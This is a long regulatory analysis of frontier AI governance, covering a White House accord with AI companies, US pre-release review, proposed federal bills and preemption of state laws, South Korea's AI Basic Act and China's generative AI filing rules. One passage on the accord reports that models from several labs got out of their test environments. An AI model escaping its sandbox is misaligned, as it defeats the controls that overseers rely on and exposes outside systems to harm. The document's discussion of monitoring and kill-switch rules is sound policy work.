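On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The White House's December statement names SpaceX instead of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.

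The accord covers how companies supervise themselves and is separate from the review of individual models. It calls for four layers of control but originally gave no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to the deadlines below, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Layer | What the company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
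| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems | Plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
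| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The concern about unintended access follows the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments. The dates are tight for a company that has no auditor yet, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only to "aim" for a board committee meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

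The accord has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The text allows that its measures might eventually become law.

The Illinois statute's auditor checks mainly whether a company followed its own procedures, while the accord's auditor should go further and assess whether the controls work. The accord's audits should also start about a year earlier. But Illinois can fine a company that skips its audit, while a signatory that skips the accord's audit risks only embarrassment with the federal government.

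State law could make some of these promises enforceable. If a large developer includes them in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state can penalise it for breaking them. Even if the promise is not in the framework, a company that advertises an independent audit and never arranges one could face a deception claim like the one in California's suit against OpenAI.

### How the EU's approach differs

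A developer can work out from its own records whether a model has passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and it can contest the model's classification under published criteria. It can do neither with the NSA's benchmark, which is secret. The benchmark can catch a dangerous model that was trained with little compute, but it measures only cyber capabilities, one of the risks that providers in the EU's upper tier must assess.

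The EU also limits how officials can use their powers. The Commission normally has to let a provider reply before it acts, and the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. By contrast, the letter to Anthropic took effect the same evening, under rules that required no hearing. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) similarly criticizes the executive order for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

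The American approach has better timing because federal testers can examine a covered model before any outside customer uses it. In the EU, a provider can release a model on the same day it sends the AI Office its report, so if the model is dangerous, the Commission will usually find out after people have started using it. The EU's law is binding, but it lets companies release models without asking permission. Although the US has no such law, federal officials there have delayed one release and interrupted another.

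The US and EU systems could also conflict. The European Commission can demand access to models, but Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the US framework stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

### Is it licensing in practice?

Critics with different politics think that the US now licenses frontier models in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", as Fortune (2026) reports. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. In its view, the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was voluntary only in name. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026)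 concludes from the GPT-5.6 episode that the government had not merely singled out Anthropic.

The executive order disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement, and officials continue to call the framework voluntary. Some evidence supports this. No law bars a company from releasing a covered frontier model without review. Before Trump signed the order, some officials wanted a system that would give the government first access without letting it block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Commerce also lifted its restrictions on Anthropic within three weeks and reportedly had no plans to impose similar ones on comparable models.

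For the few companies at the frontier, federal review before release is close enough to licensing that they should plan for it. OpenAI showed officials its model, accepted their limits on who could use it, and waited for clearance before a general launch, knowing that Commerce had just forced a competitor's models off the market. The administration is right that this is not licensing in the strict sense, because a licensing law forbids an activity without permission, sets conditions for getting it, and usually lets a refused applicant appeal.

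The evidence is weaker for the months since August. The withheld messages show that officials were still clearing trusted partners in mid-September, but they don't show whether any company refused the officials' terms. If a leading developer skipped the review and suffered no consequences, that would strongly support the administration's position, but the secrecy makes such a case hard to identify.

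An informal system can be harder on a developer than a formal licence because nobody outside the process knows what a model must do to pass, when officials have to decide, or how a company could appeal. This also leaves room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives the example of officials accepting one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the other's.

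Most of these critics accept that the government should have some power. The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. Days before the June letter, Amodei had called for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The executive branch could publish its procedures immediately, but only Congress can create a clear legal power with a right of appeal, and several bills are pending there.

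## Planning for a federal law that could replace state rules

Some of the bills before Congress would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while others would leave them in place. Large developers have to meet state deadlines in January 2027 without knowing how long the laws will last.

### Why an executive order cannot repeal a state law

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It is based on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly by including a clause in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance when a company cannot obey both laws at once or when Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left no room for state regulation.

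An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. An agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only within powers Congress has given it, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. California's SB 53 therefore remains enforceable until Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

President Trump worked around this limit with Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the federal communications and trade regulators to consider using their existing powers, and called for a proposal to Congress.

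The White House published that proposal in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the proposal would keep general state laws that prohibit fraud and protect children, but would stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The three frontier laws regulate development, so they are among the laws the White House wants to displace.

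None of the three state laws has been overturned so far. Because no federal frontier AI statute exists to conflict with them, a federal lawsuit would probably need a constitutional argument, such as that California burdens interstate commerce or forces companies to speak. California's suit against OpenAI, the most prominent related case, does not test SB 53's validity because the state relies on older, general laws.

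### The main proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would preempt laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said that the state frontier laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new rules. The draft does not distinguish between federalizing these laws and preempting them, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that it could displace all three.

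Seven weeks later, the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Meanwhile, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms, based on Reuters reporting. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the draft's main terms.

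Two more proposals followed the November elections. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act soon after. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with a revised FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Developers covered | Main duties | Who checks | Can the government block a model? | State law |
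|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Public safety framework, including incident response and security of weights | Independent verification organisations | Main sanction is a fine of up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (July) | Three tiers of frontier developers | Model and incident reports for all; frameworks and audits for the upper tiers | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the top tier | Yes, by temporary emergency order | Overrides duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, with no end date |
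| Senate draft (September) | Developers of the most capable models | Duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Undecided | Yes, but the company can go to court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Frontier developers | Outside evaluation | Evaluators who need no licence | Only if the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some laws; wording under revision |
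| SAFE AI Act draft (November–December) | Developers of advanced AI | Federal evaluation regime | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Developers of advanced AI | Approval before release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes, by refusing approval | Keeps stronger state laws |

By early December, none of these proposals had become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The revised version, like the two newer proposals, does not preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Anthropic's draft still needs a member of Congress to introduce it. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends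 on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the Congress elected in November.

Other bills focus on stopping dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). An older proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to take part in Energy Department testing before releasing their models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

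### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is detailed enough to plan around. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces California's revenue test. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

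The start-up from the earlier examples has $200 million in annual revenue and few duties in California. Under the proposed federal law, if it has spent $1.2 billion on AI in three years, it would become a large developer and have to publish a framework, undergo an annual audit and register with the federal government. The maximum penalty for most violations would be $1 million a day, so a 60-day breach could cost $60 million.

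The audit for large developers closely follows the Illinois model and checks whether a company kept to its own framework. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license. The organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems.

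King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises this design because it doesn't fix technical standards in the statute. As with the Illinois audit, the weak point is that the developer chooses its verifier. The bill counters this with conflict-of-interest rules, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected. But the bill also gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes another reason to be strict.

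The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

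No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This limit might not have stopped the June letter to Anthropic, because the government could say that it acted instead to control exports to foreigners. The dispute would then be over its real reasons.

### What the preemption clause would remove

The July clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. But a state could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not "new". The clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, which favours the sponsors' reading, though a court would have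 to decide.

Some state rules would probably survive either way. The clause preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could still bring claims like those in its suit against OpenAI. SB 53's ban on retaliation against employees also seems to fall outside the listed subjects, which matters because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that the earlier draft had such protection and that an employee could now lose their job for reporting an incident to the government. An engineer covered by California's rules would probably still have a remedy, but New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

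The timing creates a larger gap, because the clause has no delayed start while federal frameworks and audits would begin a year after enactment. If the July text became law on 1 March 2027 and displaced SB 53, no American statute would require a safety framework until March 2028. Developers would need a licensed verifier later still, in late August 2028 at the earliest if the Under Secretary took the full 180 days allowed to write the rules.

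### Which proposal is closest to the EU's design?

The FRONTIER Act as introduced comes closest to the EU's rules. Like the AI Act and Code of Practice, it combines a company's own safety framework with outside assessment, reports to a regulator and a power to restrict a model, and it lets companies release models without prior approval. It goes further on models that a company uses only internally, where the reach of EU law is debatable. But it covers only catastrophic risks and has a much higher compute threshold than the EU's.

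The MONITOR Act would be stricter than EU law, since the EU's AI Office does not approve models before release. Anthropic's draft would leave the United States furthest from the European design. The European Commission can restrict a model and the provider then has to challenge the decision, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to win in court first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The Senate draft can't be compared with EU law until its drafters settle who runs the tests.

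### One national rule or a federal floor

Supporters of preemption want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". The current patchwork is fairly mild, because a developer can use one framework for all three states. The argument for preemption is stronger when applied to rules that states may pass next. If California limited the speed of AI development, as its Attorney General now proposes, a company could hardly train the same model at different speeds for California and Texas, so one state would in effect decide for the country. A federal regulator can also use classified information that states normally can't see.

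Opponents of preemption want federal law to be a floor that states can exceed, like the federal minimum wage. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that preemption would turn that floor into a ceiling. The group would accept preemption only if the federal framework is strong, and only for the specific functions Congress takes over. The conservative Representative Chip Roy also objects, calling preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best federal attempt to date but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

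The July text is narrower, but it would still preempt more state law than it replaces. Its preemption clause covers any AI model, while its duties begin at 10^26 operations. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples falls below that threshold, so its developer would have no federal duties, and no state could require the developer to disclose catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if better training methods made smaller models dangerous. One national rule makes sense for duties that the federal government enforces. For everything else, and until federal enforcement begins, the case for keeping state laws as a floor is stronger.

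### What to build now

Under almost any of these proposals, developers would still benefit from a safety framework, documented tests for catastrophic risk, secure storage of the weights, a procedure for reporting incidents and access for outside evaluators. The EU expects much the same for models in its upper tier, so a developer that sells there needs these measures even if Congress removes every state duty.

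Work tied to one state's procedures is more likely to be wasted. Examples are separate frameworks for each state, custom software for filing with New York's new office, and a five-year contract for the Illinois audit. A developer can instead publish one framework, file by hand for now, and hire the Illinois auditor for one year with an option to switch to a federal audit. It should choose an auditor who can also judge whether safeguards are adequate, because the FRONTIER Act would require that judgement for the largest companies.

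The January disclosure statements are worth filing properly because the company could reuse the work to register under the FRONTIER Act, which would require nearly the same information as the Illinois statement. The company could also start recording its AI spending monthly. No state law requires this, but the FRONTIER Act would recalculate a developer's tier on the first day of every month, and reconstructing three years of spending across a group of companies would be slow.

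## Meeting South Korea's safety and transparency duties

South Korea already has the kind of national law on frontier models that the US Congress is still debating. The AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Notices from the Ministry of Science and ICT on how to comply rank below the decree, followed by guidelines with checklists and examples. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* notes that the guidelines do not bind companies, though the ministry intends them to shape practice.

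The Act applies to "AI business operators", companies that develop AI and companies that sell products or services built on it. It does not regulate people who only use those products. It also covers foreign companies whose systems affect users or markets in Korea. Cooley warns that the two kinds of operator do not correspond to the EU's providers and deployers, so a company cannot simply carry over its European classification.

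### Three tracks, and how they overlap

Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, divides the duties into three tracks:

| Track | What triggers it | Main duties | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 31) | Generative AI or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance; label generated output | Fine for failing to tell users; corrective order for missing labels |
| Safety (Article 32) | High-performance AI | Identify, assess and reduce risks; set up risk management; submit the results to the ministry | Corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it |
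| Governance (Articles 33–35) | High-impact uses | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep humans in charge | Corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it |

If the developer of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples offers it to Koreans as a chatbot, the developer has transparency duties. It also has safety duties if the model meets the full test for high-performance AI. If the developer also uses the model to run a loan-screening service, it has governance duties for that service because loan screening is a high-impact use.

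The division is less clear when a Korean bank builds the loan service on the developer's model. The bank offers the high-impact service, but only the developer knows how the model was trained. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised the Act at a seminar in Seoul in November for not making clear who owes which duty. Kang also considered the procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims weak when an AI acts by itself and causes harm.

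### Notices and labels

A company that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on it, for example in the terms of service or on the screen. It must also label the output. Ordinary output can carry either a visible label or a machine-readable one, such as a watermark. Deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated images, video or audio, need a label that users can clearly recognise. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, adds that some or all of these duties do not apply if the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

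The ministry's guidance is more lenient toward content that stays inside a service than content that leaves it, as the International Trade Administration explains. A logo or pop-up may be enough for a chatbot's on-screen answers. A generated video that users can download should carry its own label, since later viewers may never have opened the app.

### High-impact uses

Under the statute, AI can count as high-impact only if it is used in a listed area and could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The listed areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, lending, school assessment and police use of biometric data, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the statute.

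Before launch, a company must check whether its product qualifies, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If the product qualifies, the company needs a risk management plan, a way to explain the system's results, measures to protect users, and human supervision. It must publish the main points of these arrangements, excluding trade secrets, and keep the supporting documents for five years. An assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights is optional, but government agencies must give priority to products that have had one.

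In September, Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported that the ministry was revising its guideline on what counts as high-impact, to reduce companies' uncertainty.

### Article 32, step by step

A developer first has to work out whether its model meets the three conditions for high-performance AI, which concern compute, technology and potential harm. If so, it goes through these steps:

1. Identify the risks over the model's whole life cycle, from development to use.
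2. Assess how likely and how serious each one is.
3. Reduce the risks.
4. Set up a risk management system that can detect and respond to safety incidents.
5. Submit the results to the minister.

In summer 2026 the ministry consulted on a draft notice that would turn these steps into detailed rules, including a staged procedure for reporting incidents. The software industry association BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, published *Comments on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) on 24 August. The association asked the ministry to wait until a wider review of the Act was finished, so that companies would not build procedures for rules that might soon change.

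The draft defines risk by possible harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights, which BSA points out include equality, privacy, free expression and property under Korea's constitution. California's rules deal with mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, so a risk assessment written only for California would leave out much of what the Korean draft covers. For example, a model that systematically gave women worse career advice might belong in the Korean assessment but not in the Californian one.

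No model has so far been publicly found to meet all three conditions. A model may have passed 10^26 FLOP without such a finding, because its developer can still argue that its risks are not broad or serious enough. The Act's contents list, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), has an article on confirming high-impact AI but none on confirming high-performance AI. A developer in doubt can ask the ministry's help desk and should keep a written record of its reasoning.

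### When fine-tuning takes a model over the line

Under the draft notice, the safety duties apply to developers of high-performance AI and to any company that turns a smaller model into high-performance AI by substantially changing it. All computing related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, counts toward a model's training total, but a company can leave out work that did not materially improve performance.

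Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, and a Korean company fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the change is substantial and the other two conditions hold, the Korean company has all the safety duties and the original developer has none, even though the developer did 94% of the computing. In the EU, the same company would normally not become the model's provider, because it added far less than a third of the original compute.

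BSA objects that a company fine-tuning a model often cannot see the original training data, architecture or test results, so it cannot assess the risks they create. BSA wants the draft to define "substantial change" and to limit the fine-tuning company's duties to the risks its own changes cause.

BSA is right about the missing information. But under its proposal, it's possible that nobody would have to assess the finished model as a whole, since the original developer would still be below the threshold. It would be better to require the original developer to give the modifier the information it needs. BSA also asks the ministry to state that Article 32 applies to models, not systems. Otherwise a developer whose model runs in 200 products might not know whether to submit one assessment or 200.

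### Appointing a domestic representative

A foreign company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a representative there if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year.
- It had revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year.
- It had more than a million Korean users a day on average during the last three months of the previous year.
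- The ministry has fined it for ignoring a corrective order.

The test for AI revenue is the easiest to meet. Shin & Kim and Cooley describe it without limiting it to sales in Korea, so a start-up that earns $200 million a year entirely from AI would be about 30 times over the limit, even if few of its customers were Korean. The user test matters more for a free service, but it can apply months after the service becomes popular. A free chatbot that launches in February 2027 and attracts two million Koreans a day would not meet that test until 2028.

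The representative submits the company's Article 32 results, handles requests to confirm whether a product is high-impact, and supports the measures for high-impact AI. Unlike the EU's rule for general-purpose models, Korea's rule exempts small foreign companies, but it covers AI systems as well as models.

### Investigations, orders and fines

The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order a company to correct it or suspend the service. Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* notes that a company that disobeys such an order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The same maximum applies to a company that fails to tell users about AI, lacks a required representative, or refuses an inspection. Cooley's list of fines does not include one for failing to assess a model's risks, so the ministry would normally issue an order before fining a developer that neglected Article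 32.

Suspension is a more serious threat than the fine. A company that earns 10 billion won a year from AI services in Korea takes in about 27 million won a day, so a suspension of little more than a day would cost it as much as the maximum fine.

The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, in which it will generally not investigate or fine anyone. The exceptions are cases involving deaths, human rights violations or, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, damage to the nation. The duties have applied since January 2026, and the grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, so a developer should not wait for an announcement before preparing its notices and risk assessments.

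### How the Act compares with EU law

Korea and the EU both combine transparency rules, stricter duties for sensitive uses and a separate layer for the largest models. Korea's threshold for that layer is ten times the EU's. The ministry took the American figure of 10^26 into account in setting it.

The fines differ far more. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum is about 30,000 times the Korean one.

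European rules are also more detailed about how to test a model. The Code of Practice covers outside evaluators, the access they need and the conditions for release. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, found that the Korean Act gives little detail on the scope of its duties. The ministry's published guideline on advanced AI safety is voluntary. A developer that has prepared a full EU safety file will already have done most of the work for Article 32, but a minimal Korean submission would fall well short of EU requirements.

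### Was South Korea first?

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), published the day the Act took effect, reported that Korean officials described the safety duties for frontier AI as a world first. The EU's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk had already applied for more than five months, since August 2025. California's law also took effect shortly before Korea's.

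The officials' claim is true only in the narrow sense that South Korea can say it was the first country to bring such duties into force through a national law, because the EU is not a country and California is a state. New models in the EU had to comply from the start, although the EU's AI Office could not enforce the duties until August 2026 and models already on the European market have until August 2027 to comply. The officials could cite these delays in support of their claim, but Korea also put its own investigations and fines on hold.

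### Too heavy or too light?

Critics in the United States criticized the Act before it took effect. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft decree's transparency duties, impact assessments and process for identifying high-impact AI. ITIF complained that the Act's broad definitions cover ordinary tools and that its reporting rules focus on process rather than results.

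Civil society groups, by contrast, called the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to Lee (2025) in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*.

Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly discussing different tracks. Labelling affects every company that puts a generative tool on the Korean market, including small ones that pose little danger. The safety track affects very few companies, and the maximum fine is trivial for a leading developer, so the Act is most demanding where the risk is low. The power to suspend a service is the best answer to the criticism that the law is too weak, but the ministry would have to show that it is willing to use that power.

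The ministry defends what it calls "minimum regulation". In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called for bold acceleration of research and industrial use, along with brakes that work. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* (박, 2026) reports Bae's view that a leading country that adjusts its speed is in a very different position from one that slows down while trying to catch up. This argument supports a high threshold and light duties for Korean start-ups. It is a weaker defence of the small fine, which deters a foreign giant no more than it deters a local newcomer.

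### What may change next

The amendments in effect so far mostly promote AI. The July 2026 amendments concern public purchasing of AI products and support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

A 50-member group of academics and representatives of industry and civil society has been reviewing the Act since March, and a smaller group began drafting new provisions in September. 이 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that the ministry planned to make changes in the fourth quarter. If members disagree sharply about a provision, the drafters may write alternative versions of it.

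*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) summarises nine amendment bills that legislators introduced between 22 June and 3 August. The most important one for frontier developers would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. This could cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold, much as designation can in the EU. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. A third would split the labelling duty, so that developers add machine-readable marks and companies running a service add visible ones.

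On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should generally amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties before adding to them. It allowed for fast legislation if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life or fundamental rights that current law cannot handle (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Clearer definitions and simpler labels fit this policy well. The bill on designating dangerous models would add duties, so its supporters will probably have to show that Article 32 is not enough.

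## Offering a model to the public in China

Under China's binding rules on generative AI, a developer's duties depend on whether it offers a service to the public. The rules have no equivalent of South Korea's 10^26 FLOP threshold or the EU's upper tier, so a small chatbot and the country's most capable model go through the same procedure. The authorities normally have to clear a service before it opens.

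### Who has to file

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Supply through an API counts as a service. The Measures exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

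The Measures therefore cover a bank's chatbot for account holders but not a writing assistant for its own staff. It is less clear whether they cover a developer that sells API access only to other businesses, because the Measures do not specify whether business customers are "the public". If one of those customers puts the model in a consumer app, someone will have to file.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Regulators read this phrase broadly, so the provider of a chatbot that anyone can sign up for should expect to file, even if the chatbot only offers recipes.

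The article leads to two procedures. The first, the algorithm filing, comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A provider submits details of its algorithm online within 10 working days of starting the service, and officials have 30 working days to process a complete submission. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has added a second, heavier procedure for generative AI services, which a provider completes before launch. Officials also call this a filing, but it works much like a licence because they test the model and can withhold the filing number.

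### Checking the training data

Most of the technical detail is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. It is formally a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so applicants can hardly ignore it.

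The company first takes a random sample from each data source, such as a website or a purchased dataset. If more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It takes a second sample after collection and applies the same limit. If 60 of 1,000 sampled posts from a web forum fail, the company has to give up the whole forum, even if it could have removed those posts. If only 40 fail, it can use the forum but must still filter the data before training.

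The company must also keep records of where its data came from, respect robots.txt files and obtain consent for personal information. It must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

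### Test questions and pass rates

The standard lists 31 safety risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information.

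The company writes its own test questions and has to update them at least once a month. The tests work as follows:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 answers checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
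| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The first bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks related to core values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company chooses how to distribute the remaining 870.

The 90% threshold applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes bad answers, so a company cannot pass by putting a strict filter on a badly trained model. The live service still needs filters, including a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords that the company updates weekly.

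The third test prevents companies from passing the second with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model has to discuss these subjects acceptably while still refusing questions that obviously invite banned content, and this distinction may be hard to teach to a model trained mostly on foreign text.

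A developer should aim well above the pass marks, because the result depends partly on which questions the testers draw. A model that would refuse exactly 95% of all suitable questions has only a slightly better than even chance of refusing at least 285 in a sample of 300. If it would refuse 97%, the chance rises to about 98%.

### From the provincial office to the CAC

The company applies to the cyberspace office of its province or municipality. The application includes a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the company's rules for labelling training data, the keyword list and the test questions. The local office checks the documents, tries out the model and may send the application back for changes. It then passes the file to the CAC, which does its own review and issues the number.

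The Interim Measures set no deadline for this decision. Practitioners usually allow three to six months, and longer if the model fails a test. A company planning a September launch would be wise to apply by March and avoid retraining the model while it waits. Under the standard, an important update requires a new internal safety assessment, and a large change may mean going back to the regulator.

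By official count, 302 services had been filed by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. Not all of these are separately trained foundation models, because a company that fine-tunes someone else's model for its own service may also need a full filing.

### The lighter route for applications

A company that only calls a filed model, for instance through its API, can usually register its application with the local office instead of repeating the national review. It must show users the underlying model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, local offices had registered 105 applications this way.

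A travel agency in Chengdu that adds an already filed model to its app and changes only the instructions it sends with each question should only need to register. If the agency instead downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on old customer emails and runs it on its own servers, it should expect to make a full filing, because nobody has tested the fine-tuned model.

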